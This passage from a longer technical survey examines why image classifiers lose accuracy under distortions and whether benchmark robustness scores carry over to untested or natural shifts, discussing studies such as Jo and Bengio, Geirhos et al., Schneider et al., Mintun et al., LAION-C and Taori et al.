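A classifier relies on a statistic if it uses the statistic as evidence for a label, as when orange fur counts towards "fox". A fall in accuracy when a distortion changes a statistic doesn't by itself show that the classifier relies on that statistic. A barcode scanner can fail in dim light, even though it identifies products by the widths of the bars and doesn't use brightness as evidence of which product it is scanning.

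There are three other ways to explain a drop:

- **Lost information.** The distortion removed evidence that any classifier would need, so the first premise is false.
- **Upset scaling.** The evidence is still in the input, but the distortion has pushed the numbers inside the network out of the range that its later layers can handle. The barcode scanner's failure is similar.
- **Unfamiliarity.** The network never met such inputs in training, so nothing determined how it would respond to them.

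Several of these causes can contribute to the same drop, and the experiments below help estimate how much each matters. The second premise also needs care, because few distortions change only low-level statistics. For example, a blur weakens fine wave patterns that also form the sharp edge of a dog's ear.

### Jo and Bengio's filters

Jo and Bengio wanted to know how networks could score so well on ordinary test images and yet fail on images with tiny adversarial changes. They suggested that training and test photographs share surface statistics, which a network can learn instead of the objects. One such regularity is that the power $P$ of the wave patterns in natural photographs falls with their frequency $w$, roughly as

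$$P(w)\propto\frac{1}{|w|^{2-\eta}},$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that depends on the type of picture.

To test this idea, they made two filtered versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The low-pass version kept only the broader wave patterns, up to the limits given earlier. For the other, they picked about 10% of the wave patterns at random, separately for red, green and blue, and removed the same ones from every picture. They then trained networks with 92 and 200 layers on either the original images or one filtered version, and tested each network on all three. The table shows the percent accuracy of the 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10.

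| Training images | Unfiltered test | Low-pass test | Random-filter test | Largest gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 94.8 | 76.6 | 88.7 | 18.2 |
| Low-pass | 93.7 | 92.9 | 82.9 | 10.7 |
| Random filter | 93.5 | 65.8 | 94.1 | 28.3 |
| All three | 94.6 | 92.8 | 93.7 | 1.9 |

The network trained on randomly filtered images had the largest gap, 28 points. The network trained on ordinary images lost 18 points under the low-pass filter. On SVHN the corresponding gaps were 8 and 6 points. Increasing the depth from 92 to 200 layers made little difference. It narrowed the gap from about 20 points to 18 for the network trained on ordinary images and left the other gap at 28. Jo and Bengio trained from a single random starting point, so the two-point improvement could be due to chance.

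Lost information explains little of the drop on CIFAR-10. A network trained on low-pass images scored 92.9% on them, so about 16 of the 18 lost points were recoverable. Lost information explains more of the drop on SVHN, where accuracy fell from 98.1% to 91.7% under the filter and training on low-pass images raised it only to 95.1%. Nearly half of that drop may be because the filter made the digits harder to read.

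Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the results well either. The network trained on low-pass images did slightly better on unfiltered images than on low-pass ones, even though it was trained without fine detail. The network trained on unfiltered images was 18 points less accurate on low-pass ones. In both cases, the training and test images differed by the same wave patterns, but accuracy fell only when those patterns were removed. This is good evidence that the network trained on unfiltered images was using fine detail.

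Jo and Bengio's results don't establish their further conclusion that such networks are not learning high-level abstractions. The network trained on unfiltered images got 76.6% of the low-pass filtered images right, where guessing would give 10%, so it had learned something that survives the filter. It may have used both an object's outline and its fine detail, and done worse when the filter removed the detail.

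Training on all three versions reduced the gap to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on SVHN. Jo and Bengio think it more likely that these networks had become superficially robust to three particular sets of statistics than that they had learned the objects, and that another filter would probably open a new gap.

This result weakens the paper's conclusion if it is meant to apply to networks in general, because the same design lost almost no accuracy when trained on more varied images. It supports the narrower claim that a network trained on images with uniform statistics will come to depend on those statistics. It can't show what the network trained on varied images learned, since a network that recognises objects and one that has learned three sets of cues would both close the gap in accuracy. Testing on a fourth filter could distinguish the two, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

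Results are mixed on whether training on some distortions improves accuracy on others. In the noise experiments described earlier, networks trained on other distortions stayed close to chance on the type of noise left out. But Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained networks on every available CIFAR-10 distortion except reduced contrast, and accuracy under reduced contrast still rose from 82.3% to 90.2%. Those networks had learned something broader than the specific distortions in their training, although one of those distortions, fog, also lowers contrast.

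### Which frequencies classifiers use

Yin and colleagues also studied how much information different frequencies contain by training and testing networks on severely filtered ImageNet pictures. Guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. The networks still scored above 30% with a low-pass filter that left only blobs of colour, and about 50% with a high-pass filter that left almost nothing visible to people.

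A picture contains evidence that networks can use but people can't see, which complicates the first premise of the argument. People may recognise the object as easily as before even though the distortion has removed evidence that the network was using. In that case, "the distortion removed information" and "the network relied on a low-level statistic" describe the same event. Tests showing that people still recognise the content therefore can't rule out a loss of useful evidence.

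Yin and colleagues mapped networks' sensitivity by adding one wave pattern at a time to test images, always at the same strength, and recording the error rate for each frequency. Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some patterns reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 30%, and stronger ones to below 10%, with the objects still recognisable. But these maps measure interference, and a pattern can disrupt a network that doesn't use that frequency as evidence. A loud hum can similarly stop a listener from following a conversation, even though the listener doesn't use the hum to understand it.

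Networks also differ in which frequencies affect them most. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, calculated how much a network's error would change if each wave pattern in the input became slightly stronger or weaker. They found that the most influential frequencies depended on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. A general statement such as "networks use high frequencies" is therefore unreliable, even for networks trained on the same pictures.

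Training can shift this sensitivity, with side effects. The table shows some of Yin and colleagues' results on distorted CIFAR-10 images, in percent accuracy averaged over five severities. AutoAugment is a mixture of image changes that its developers chose to improve accuracy on undistorted images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes so that it would not overlap with the test distortions.

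| Training | Clean | Impulse noise | Speckle noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 54.3 | 70.4 | 90.0 | 82.3 |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 83.1 | 91.7 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| With AutoAugment | 96.9 | 85.6 | 81.3 | 94.6 | 95.3 |

Yin and colleagues explain the second row by frequency. Compared with natural pictures, noise is strong at high frequencies, so training with noise teaches a network to ignore them and depend more on low ones. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies, so they then do more damage. To compare distortions, they measured the share of each change that lies at high frequencies:

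$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}.$$

Here $X$ is the clean image, $C(X)$ is the distorted image, and $H$ is a high-pass filter. Noise training tended to help more when a larger share of the distortion's energy lay at high frequencies.

Researchers tested whether frequency alone explains the effect of fog by training a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. If it did, this network should have handled fog better than an ordinary one. Instead, its accuracy under the thickest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. Real fog differs from this noise in where the light and dark regions fall and in how it lowers the contrast of the object, neither of which appears in the average spectrum. A drop in accuracy under a distortion that changes low frequencies is therefore weak evidence that the network uses low frequencies.

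One of their ImageNet results suggests interference instead. Placing a mild high-pass filter in front of a network lowered its accuracy on clean images from 76.2% to 75.0% but raised its accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6%. The network did nearly as well on clean images without the patterns that the filter removed, so at least part of the unfiltered network's loss in fog came from changes to patterns it hardly needed. On CIFAR-10, however, a high-pass filter lowered accuracy under every distortion.

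### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) found a way to study what a classifier relies on without depending on a drop in accuracy. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, such as AlexNet and the ResNets.) They first made greyscale, silhouette and outline versions of 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. People and four networks recognised the greyscale versions about as well as the originals. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes and worse still on the outlines.

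The networks' fall in accuracy on silhouettes and outlines could mean that they relied on texture, which these images lack. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that unfamiliarity could also explain it, because a line drawing is very unlike anything the networks had seen in training.

They therefore made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture suggested different answers, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, a method that repaints one picture with the textures of another. All the objects and textures came from pictures that the four networks had labelled correctly. Observers chose from 16 categories and were told that there was no right or wrong answer. The table includes only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

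| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Networks often answer "elephant" when shown a cat with elephant skin. The unfamiliarity of the picture could explain answers such as "boat" or "oven", but not why "elephant" is so common. Lost information doesn't explain it either, since people had no trouble finding the shape. A conflict between cues is therefore much better evidence than a fall in accuracy that a network relies on a particular cue.

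The test has its own limits. The table leaves out the many answers that matched neither cue. Style transfer also uses a trained network to define texture, so its textures may be especially easy for similar networks to detect. And a network that favors texture when the cues disagree may still use shape when they agree.

The preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary ImageNet. The same design could therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet did little to encourage this. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes, included the correct label among its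 five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of repainted pictures when it was trained and tested on those.

The network trained on repainted pictures also did better than the ordinary one under noise, changes of contrast, high-pass filters and most of the other distortions, though it did worse under blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training on ordinary and repainted pictures together lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. This fits the view that reliance on texture causes some of the errors. But the paintings also vary widely in colour and contrast, so the network may have benefited from that variety rather than from using shape. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the poor results under blur are a similar side effect, because paintings contain a lot of fine detail.

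### Repairing the network's scaling

Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. Each layer has many feature detectors, and each detector produces a value $z$ for every part of the image. Batch normalisation subtracts the detector's average $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

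During training, the software computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of images. For testing, it normally uses stored values that represent the whole training set.

A distortion can make these stored values wrong. Suppose an edge detector's output has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on clean images. A strong edge with the value 8 becomes (8 − 4)/2 = 2. If the contrast of every image is halved, the same edge might produce 4, which becomes (4 − 4)/2 = 0, so later layers receive the value that an average output would give on clean images. On the low-contrast images, the detector's own average would be 2 and its standard deviation 1. Normalizing with these values gives (4 − 2)/1 = 2, as before.

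Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored values in this way. The method needs a set of distorted images but no labels, and it leaves the network's learned weights unchanged. When only a few images are available, it mixes their average $\mu_t$ with the stored average $\mu_s$:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\mu_t,$$

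where $n$ is the number of distorted images and $N$ sets how much weight the stored average gets. It treats the variance in the same way. With $N=16$ and a single image, the stored average keeps 94% of the weight.

These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C:

| Distorted images used | mCE | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.7 | 39.2% |
| 8 | 65.0 | 48.6% |
| All 50,000 | 62.2 | 50.7% |

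Even one image lowered mCE to 71.4. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently obtained a similar improvement in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, with accuracy rising from 39.2% to 48.7%. They report that about 32 images are enough for a large gain.

Distortion had lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 points on average, and the new averages restored 11.5 points, nearly a third of the drop. That part of the drop can't be due to lost information, because the repair adds nothing about the individual image being classified. The network also doesn't have to learn any new features. Schneider and colleagues infer that the features the network relies on are still present in the distorted images, and that the drop is mostly due to changes in the averages and spreads. The recovery supports the first claim for many images, but "mostly" seems too strong when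 two thirds of the drop remained.

A control experiment supports their account of how the repair works. When they mixed all the distortions and severities together, the new averages matched none of them well, and the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Re-estimating the averages also doesn't help with every kind of difficult image. On a collection of undistorted photographs chosen because networks get them wrong, the error rate stayed above 99%.

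The problem is not specific to batch normalisation. ResNet-50 networks trained with two alternatives that don't depend on stored averages had mCEs of 72.0 and 72.4, better than the ordinary network's 76.7 but much worse than the repaired network's 62.2. Schneider and colleagues suggest that distortion also shifts the numbers inside these networks, but the shift is harder to correct because no separate set of averages records it.

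### What a successful repair leaves open

A classifier can rely on the altered statistic even if a repair restores its accuracy. As an extreme example, suppose a classifier tells foxes from wolves using only the average blue value of the animal's fur. Foxes have a value of 60 and wolves 120, and the classifier answers "fox" below 90. A tint that multiplies blue by 0.7 changes the values to 42 and 84, so the classifier calls every animal a fox. If the two animals are equally common, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

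Replacing the old average of 90 with the new one, 63, restores accuracy to 100%, although the classifier still uses only colour. The recovery shows that the animals still differed in colour after the tint and that the classifier failed because its dividing line was in the wrong place. To discover that it relies on colour, an experimenter would have to break the link between colour and animal, for example by showing it an orange wolf.

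In the same example, if all the tinted photographs showed wolves, their average would be 84, and the classifier would place its dividing line in the middle of the wolves. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling the test images so that each batch contains a mixture of classes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried a repair that changes the picture itself. They used a form of adaptive histogram equalisation, which evens out the tones in each small region and limits the increase in contrast. It lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5, with small improvements on nearly all distortions. The error rate on clean images also fell, from 23.87% to 23.55%.

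An improvement of 2.2 points suggests that uneven tone accounts for only a small part of the network's errors on ImageNet-C. One reason is that few of the fifteen distortions change tone. ResNet-50's average error under the brightness distortion was about 32%, and reducing it to the clean error would lower mCE by only 1 point. Equalisation can't restore detail that a blur has removed, and it can make noise more visible. We can therefore infer little from the 2.2-point improvement about how much accuracy equalisation would recover if only brightness or contrast changed.

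Hendrycks and Dietterich also trained the network for five more passes through equalised images, so equalisation alone may not explain the improvement. The extra training may have helped, or the network may have learned to use the equalised tones. A cleaner test would be to give a second copy of the network the same extra training on ordinary images. Re-estimating the averages avoids this problem because the weights stay fixed.

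### Distorting the training data as well

All the drops discussed so far come from testing a network on a distortion that was absent from its training. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) applied each distortion to both the training and the test images. The network correctly identified which of three large collections of web images a picture came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers who tried the same task, with no limit on time or labelled examples, averaged 45.4%.

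One explanation for the network's success was that the collections differed in some technical way, such as their JPEG compression or the way their files stored colours. Liu and He tried to disrupt such traces and trained a new network for each distortion:

| Distortion of training and test images | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 84.7% |
| Random colour changes, weaker and stronger | 81.1%, 80.2% |
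| Gaussian noise, weaker and stronger | 77.3%, 75.1% |
| Blur, weaker and stronger | 80.9%, 78.1% |
| Reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Reduced to 32 by 32 pixels | 68.4% |

Each network had trained on images like those in its test, so disrupted scaling and unfamiliarity can't explain these small drops. The results show that a network can identify the collections without exact colours or without the finest detail. Liu and He conclude that low-level traces are not the main reason for the high accuracy.

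Liu and He's results show what the task requires, which is a different question from the one Jo and Bengio asked. They don't show what the original network used. That network might have relied heavily on colour, and the network trained on randomly coloured images might have learned to use something else that works almost as well. Finding out what the original network used would require testing it without retraining, and then the other explanations for a drop in accuracy would apply again.

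The distortion must also vary from image to image. If an experimenter gave every fox and wolf in the training and test sets the same tint, a new classifier would learn to divide the animals at a blue value of 63, and its accuracy would not show whether colour was necessary. Random colour changes make the blue value less reliable, which encourages the classifier to use other evidence.

Liu and He applied only one distortion at a time, so each network could still use traces that its own distortion left intact. Changing the colours, for instance, doesn't remove all signs of compression. A very small network, with about 7,000 adjustable numbers, reached 72.4% on undistorted images, so fairly simple cues may explain some of the accuracy. But a larger network trained on the same task also learned something about what the pictures show, though far less than networks trained by standard methods.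 A simple classifier that used its features to recognise objects scored 27.7% on ImageNet, compared with 6.7% for features from an untrained network.

### Newer networks and the choice of experiment

The size of each effect depends on the network, so figures for ResNet-50 are a poor guide to current models. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues found that replacing the stored averages lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. It made almost no difference when the same design had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and it made a larger version slightly worse, raising its mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. Outdated averages were therefore not an important cause of the remaining errors in these two networks. Many current image models are transformers, which usually normalise each input separately and have no stored averages to replace.

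More recent experiments still show that training affects what a network relies on. In the 2026 event-camera study, accuracy on the same photographs fell by very different amounts for two versions of the same design, so lost information can't explain the difference. The 2025 retraining experiment on LAION-C showed that lost information did not cause most of a large transformer's drop in accuracy under uneven brightness. It did not show whether the original network's drop came from upset scaling, unfamiliarity or reliance on normal brightness patterns.

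Steady accuracy doesn't show that a network ignores the altered feature either. A network may use colour when it is available and shape when it isn't, so greyscale pictures would hardly affect it. Pictures in which colour suggests one class and shape suggests another could reveal this. A similar audio test could check whether OpenL3 links missing high frequencies with poor-quality video, which is still a guess.

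The table lists experiments that can distinguish between the explanations and, for each experiment, the result that would be informative. No single experiment is enough to prove reliance.

| Experiment | Informative result | Explanation it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test people on the distorted inputs | People stay accurate | Loss of the evidence that people use | Loss of evidence that only the network uses |
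| Train on distorted inputs, test on new distorted ones | Accuracy recovers | Lost information | Upset scaling, unfamiliarity or reliance |
| Train on distorted inputs, test on clean ones | Accuracy stays high | Unfamiliarity as a sufficient cause | Reliance on what the distortion removes, or upset scaling |
| Replace the stored averages and keep the weights | Accuracy recovers | Lost information | Reliance on relative differences in the same statistic |
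| Replace the stored averages and keep the weights | Accuracy stays low | Outdated averages as the main cause | Lost information, unfamiliarity or reliance |
| Correct the input, for example by equalising its tones, without further training | Accuracy recovers | Lost information | Upset scaling, unfamiliarity or reliance |
| Combine cues from two different classes | Answers follow one cue | Unfamiliarity or lost information as the whole explanation | Use of the other cue when the two agree |
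| Vary the statistic at random in training and test data | Accuracy stays high | The task requires that statistic | Reliance on it by the original network |

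## Whether a score carries over to untested distortions

A benchmark contains a limited number of distortions, but classifiers in use meet changes that nobody has tested. People may take a good score as evidence for any of three claims about a classifier:

- It is robust to the distortions in the test, and will do about as well on new inputs changed in the same ways.
- It is robust to artificial distortions that the test left out.
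- It is robust to natural distribution shifts, which arise from how people collect data, such as when photographs come from another country or another kind of camera.

The score directly supports only the claim about tested distortions. Extending it to other artificial distortions assumes that whatever helped the classifier on the tested ones will also help on the others. That assumption failed in the 2018 noise experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, where networks stayed close to chance on the type of noise left out of their training.

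A score on distortions may not carry over to natural shifts, such as the change from photographs of French kitchens to photographs of Kenyan ones. A distortion is a fixed operation on pixels or audio samples, and no such operation can reproduce the differences in stoves, pots and camera angles. A network that handles every kind of blur may still fail on a stove unlike any in its training data. Natural shifts are also harder to measure because there is no clean version of the same photograph for comparison, so if accuracy falls, the new photographs may just be harder to classify.

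### When training resembles the test

Developers who train networks on altered images usually leave out the exact distortions that the benchmark uses, to keep the test fair. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argued that this isn't enough, because an alteration allowed in training can produce nearly the same picture as one of the benchmark's distortions.

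They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one type of alteration, and tested them on motion blur. None of the networks had trained on motion blur. Those trained with geometric changes, such as shifting the picture sideways, did much better than a network trained on clean images, while those trained with colour changes did no better. The software had overlaid several altered copies of each picture. If $x_i$ is a pixel and $x_{i-1}$ and $x_{i-2}$ are its neighbours to the left, overlaying three copies shifted by 0, 1 and 2 pixels gives

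$$\frac{x_i+x_{i-1}+x_{i-2}}{3},$$

which is a short horizontal motion blur under another name.

Colour changes can overlap in the same way. Afifi and Brown's random colour shifts prepared a network for real white-balance errors almost as well as accurate imitations of those errors did. A white-balance test would therefore be weak evidence of how well a network trained with such shifts copes with unfamiliar colours.

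Mintun and colleagues measured the resemblance between training alterations and test distortions with a network trained only on ordinary images. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the network's embedding of image $x$. An alteration or distortion $t$ moves each embedding by some amount, and the average movement over a fixed set of images describes $t$:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two operations are similar if they move the embeddings in a similar way, even if their formulas have nothing in common. To compare a training method with a test distortion, the software draws a large set $A$ of random alterations from the method and finds the one closest to the distortion's average effect. This gives the minimal sample distance,

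$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $c$ runs over random versions of the distortion. For example, suppose a distortion moves embeddings by (3, 0) on average and a training method's three sampled alterations move them by (0, 4), (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The nearest is (3, 1), so the minimal sample distance is 1. The average of the three is (0, 2), which is 3.6 away from the distortion.

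The training alteration nearest to the test distortion matters more than the average one because networks learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of training images with impulse noise fell, the distance between the average training alteration and the average test distortion grew steadily, but the error rate stayed low until the share was almost zero. The minimal sample distance, which uses the nearest training alteration, also stayed low.

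They then made 512 training methods from every combination of nine basic alterations, five geometric and four involving colour. For each of the fifteen CIFAR-10-C distortions, they ranked the methods by distance and by error rate. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions. Training methods that were closer to a distortion usually led to fewer errors on it.

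The distances were specific to particular pairs of training method and distortion. Adding solarising, which creates bright pixels, brought a training method much closer to impulse noise but hardly changed its distance from motion blur, while adding sideways shifts did the reverse. This makes it less likely that the correlation arose simply because methods with more alterations are better in general and also more likely to contain a near match. The mixture experiment is further evidence against that explanation because it changed the share of matching images directly.

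Brightness was one of the exceptions and correlated poorly. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their network may not represent changes in brightness well because brightness is a single low-level statistic that already varies a lot between photographs. The measure is therefore less trustworthy for simple changes of tone, and perhaps for tints, than for noise or blur.

### A second set of distortions

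If similarity explains much of the success on ImageNet-C, that success may not carry over to dissimilar distortions. Mintun and colleagues tested this by choosing ten new distortions far from those of ImageNet-C on their scale. They called the new set ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ (ImageNet-C-bar). Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on it than on the original set. Some still beat ordinary training, but the remaining benefit varied by method.

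Developers now often report both sets. The table shows results from *Suppress and Diversify* for a plain ResNet-50 and four training methods with similar clean accuracy. Lower mCE is better.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Label smoothing (less confident training labels) | 76.6% | 75.2 | 77.1 |
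| AugMix (blends altered copies of one picture) | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Mixup (blends two pictures and their labels) | 76.7% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| TrivialAugment (one random alteration per picture) | 76.7% | 70.3 | 75.5 |

TrivialAugment is the best method on ImageNet-C but falls behind both Mixup and AugMix on ImageNet-C-bar. A developer who chose by ImageNet-C alone would have picked a worse method for the ten distortions in ImageNet-C-bar. All four methods still beat ordinary training on both sets.

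The paper's own method favours early feature detectors that respond similarly to clean and corrupted images. It was added to 11 combinations of network and training method and tested on four sets of distorted photographs. Averaging the published results gives the following:

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet-C | Average fall in mCE | Combinations improved |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet-C | Nothing | 3.7 | 11 of 11 |
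| ImageNetV2-C | New photographs, same 15 distortions | 3.0 | 11 of 11 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | 12 distortions that take account of a scene's depth | 1.7 | 11 of 11 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | 10 distortions chosen to be dissimilar | 1.1 | 7 of 11 |

The method helped about as much on new photographs with the tested distortions as it did on ImageNet-C, but it helped less on new distortions. With AugMix, for example, it lowered mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but raised it from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. These scores aren't on exactly the same scale, because each distortion has its own reference error.

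Averaging over the four sets hides that failure. AugMix's average still improved by 2.5 points, partly because two of them use the same fifteen distortions. Testing on several sets is good practice, but developers should report each set separately and say which ones contain new distortions.

### Web-scale training data

Mintun and colleagues could list every alteration in their training methods, but nobody can do this for a network trained on hundreds of millions of web images, since people post photographs that are already blurred, noisy, foggy or heavily compressed. Li and colleagues made LAION-C because they believed ImageNet-C no longer tests such networks on anything unfamiliar.

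The LAION-C paper reports a search of LAION, a huge public collection of web images with captions, for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms. The search easily found similar images for all four groups of distortions. The paper also reports that recent networks scored high and close together on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes as LAION-C, while their scores on LAION-C were lower and varied much more.

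Finally, they measured how far each benchmark is from LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID has the same formula as the Fréchet audio distance described earlier but uses image embeddings, here from a version of CLIP. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

The search results are the most direct evidence that networks trained on LAION have been exposed to such distortions. How hard a distortion is for a network is weaker evidence about exposure, because a distortion can be hard for reasons other than unfamiliarity. LAION-C's strongest stickers hide almost the whole object, which would make it difficult to recognize even for a network trained on thousands of stickered images.

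The FID results support the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but they don't show that its distortions are absent from LAION. FID compares whole collections, much like the distance between averages that Mintun and colleagues found to be a poor guide. If one in 10,000 images in a collection of 400 million contained a particular distortion, the network would have 40,000 examples to learn from, but they would hardly affect the FID. Photo mosaics and deliberately glitched pictures are established styles on the web, so LAION probably contains images similar to some of LAION-C's distortions. Looking for the LAION images nearest to each distortion would be a better check.

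There is also a good argument that familiarity with a distortion doesn't matter. An operator whose cameras produce blurred pictures wants a network that recognises the objects in them, and has no reason to mind that it was trained on blurred pictures. Frequent exposure is a legitimate way to become reliable, and people also have long experience of fog, shadows and dirty windows.

Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, deliberately trained and tested each network on the same known distortion. They first trained a separate network for each distortion to produce the same embeddings from distorted images that an existing network produced from the clean ones. They then trained each network to classify images with that distortion and tested it on new images distorted at the same strength. On 100 ImageNet classes,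 accuracy under strong blur was 83.9%, compared with 80.1% for a network trained directly on labelled blurred images. Under strong noise, the figures were 84.6% and 82.6%.

Alexis and colleagues also tested distortions stronger than those in training. Accuracy fell, but their networks remained more accurate than the simpler ones. Their method could therefore suit a hospital whose scanner always adds the same kind of noise, even if the noise sometimes gets worse. It would help less if the type of distortion were unknown, and they leave unknown and mixed distortions to future work.

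The operator wants to know how often the classifier will be right on the inputs it is likely to receive. A test with realistic distortions is useful for this if they match the operator's equipment, even if the classifier saw similar distortions in training. Li and colleagues want to know whether a network can cope with inputs unlike its training data. A high score on familiar distortions doesn't establish that, so they ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

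LAION-C has the opposite limitation. Hardly any camera will produce a luminance checkerboard, so the benchmark is useful to an operator only if classifiers that do well on strange artificial images also tend to do well under unexpected real faults, and the LAION-C results don't show whether they do.

### Natural distribution shifts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions, adversarial patterns and seven natural shifts. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. People had checked the labels in the natural sets, so a perfect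 classifier's accuracy would not have dropped much.

A model with higher clean accuracy usually does better on the new photographs too. To find out whether a model is robust beyond this, Taori and colleagues fitted a trend to 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. Let $\beta(x)$ be the accuracy that the trend predicts on the shifted set for a model with accuracy $x$ on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the shifted set minus this prediction:

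$$\rho=a_{\text{shift}}-\beta(a_{\text{standard}}).$$

They fitted the trend as a straight line after converting both accuracies to logits, the scale used earlier for human accuracy. Suppose the line puts the logit of shifted-set accuracy 0.6 below that of standard accuracy. The trend predicts 68.7% on the shifted set for a model with 80% standard accuracy, and 83.2% for one with 90%. If the models actually score 75% and 76%, their effective robustness is +6.3 and −7.2 percentage points. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but it does much worse than the trend predicts from its standard accuracy.

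A positive value doesn't necessarily make a model useful, since a training method could raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, which they call relative robustness. (This is a different quantity from the AVROBUSTBENCH score of the same name.)

Models trained to resist adversarial patterns show why both effective and relative robustness are needed. One test scored a classifier on each video by its worst result on the frames near a chosen frame. On two video collections, these models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 and +4.9 points, meaning they lost less accuracy than other models with the same standard accuracy. But among ResNet-50 models, their relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, meaning the ordinary ResNet-50 was still more accurate on the difficult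 frames.

The trend predicted accuracy very well on most of the new photograph collections. On ImageNetV2, it explained nearly all the variation in accuracy among the ordinary models. Robustness to artificial changes predicted effective robustness to natural shifts only weakly at best, and most methods designed for robustness gave no benefit under those shifts.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Some models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of +1.5 points on ImageNetV2. One model trained on a private Google dataset of 300 million images had +1.1 points, while another trained on the same dataset had −0.2.

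*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reached a more favourable conclusion using four new collections of real images, which covered changes in artistic style, blurriness, location and camera operation, among other things. It found that larger models and artificial alterations to training images could improve robustness to real shifts, and that improvements on artificial benchmarks could carry over to real images. Models trained with the paper's new method of altering images outperformed models trained on 1,000 times as much labelled data. However, some methods that helped with changes in texture and local image statistics did not help with changes in geography, and no method helped consistently.

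The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues count only improvements beyond what clean accuracy predicts, so a larger model that improves equally on the clean and shifted test sets does not count as more robust. The two studies also used different natural shifts. Training on artificial blur could plausibly help with photographs that are really blurred, but not with photographs of unfamiliar kitchens. Hendrycks and colleagues show that transfer is possible, while Taori and colleagues, who tested more models, show that it can't be assumed.

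Recent results on street scenes are similar. In *Suppress and Diversify*, the proposed method raised the IoU of six segmentation networks by 3.0 to 6.3 points on artificially distorted street photographs. On photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow, it changed their average scores by between −0.3 and +3.8 points. Mask2Former gained the most on the artificial set, 6.3 points, but lost 0.2 in real conditions. In real fog, which the artificial set imitates, five networks improved and one stayed the same, but the average gain was only 1.4 points. The artificial results correctly suggested that the method would do little harm in real conditions, but greatly overstated how much it would help.

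### From added noise to other changes in sound

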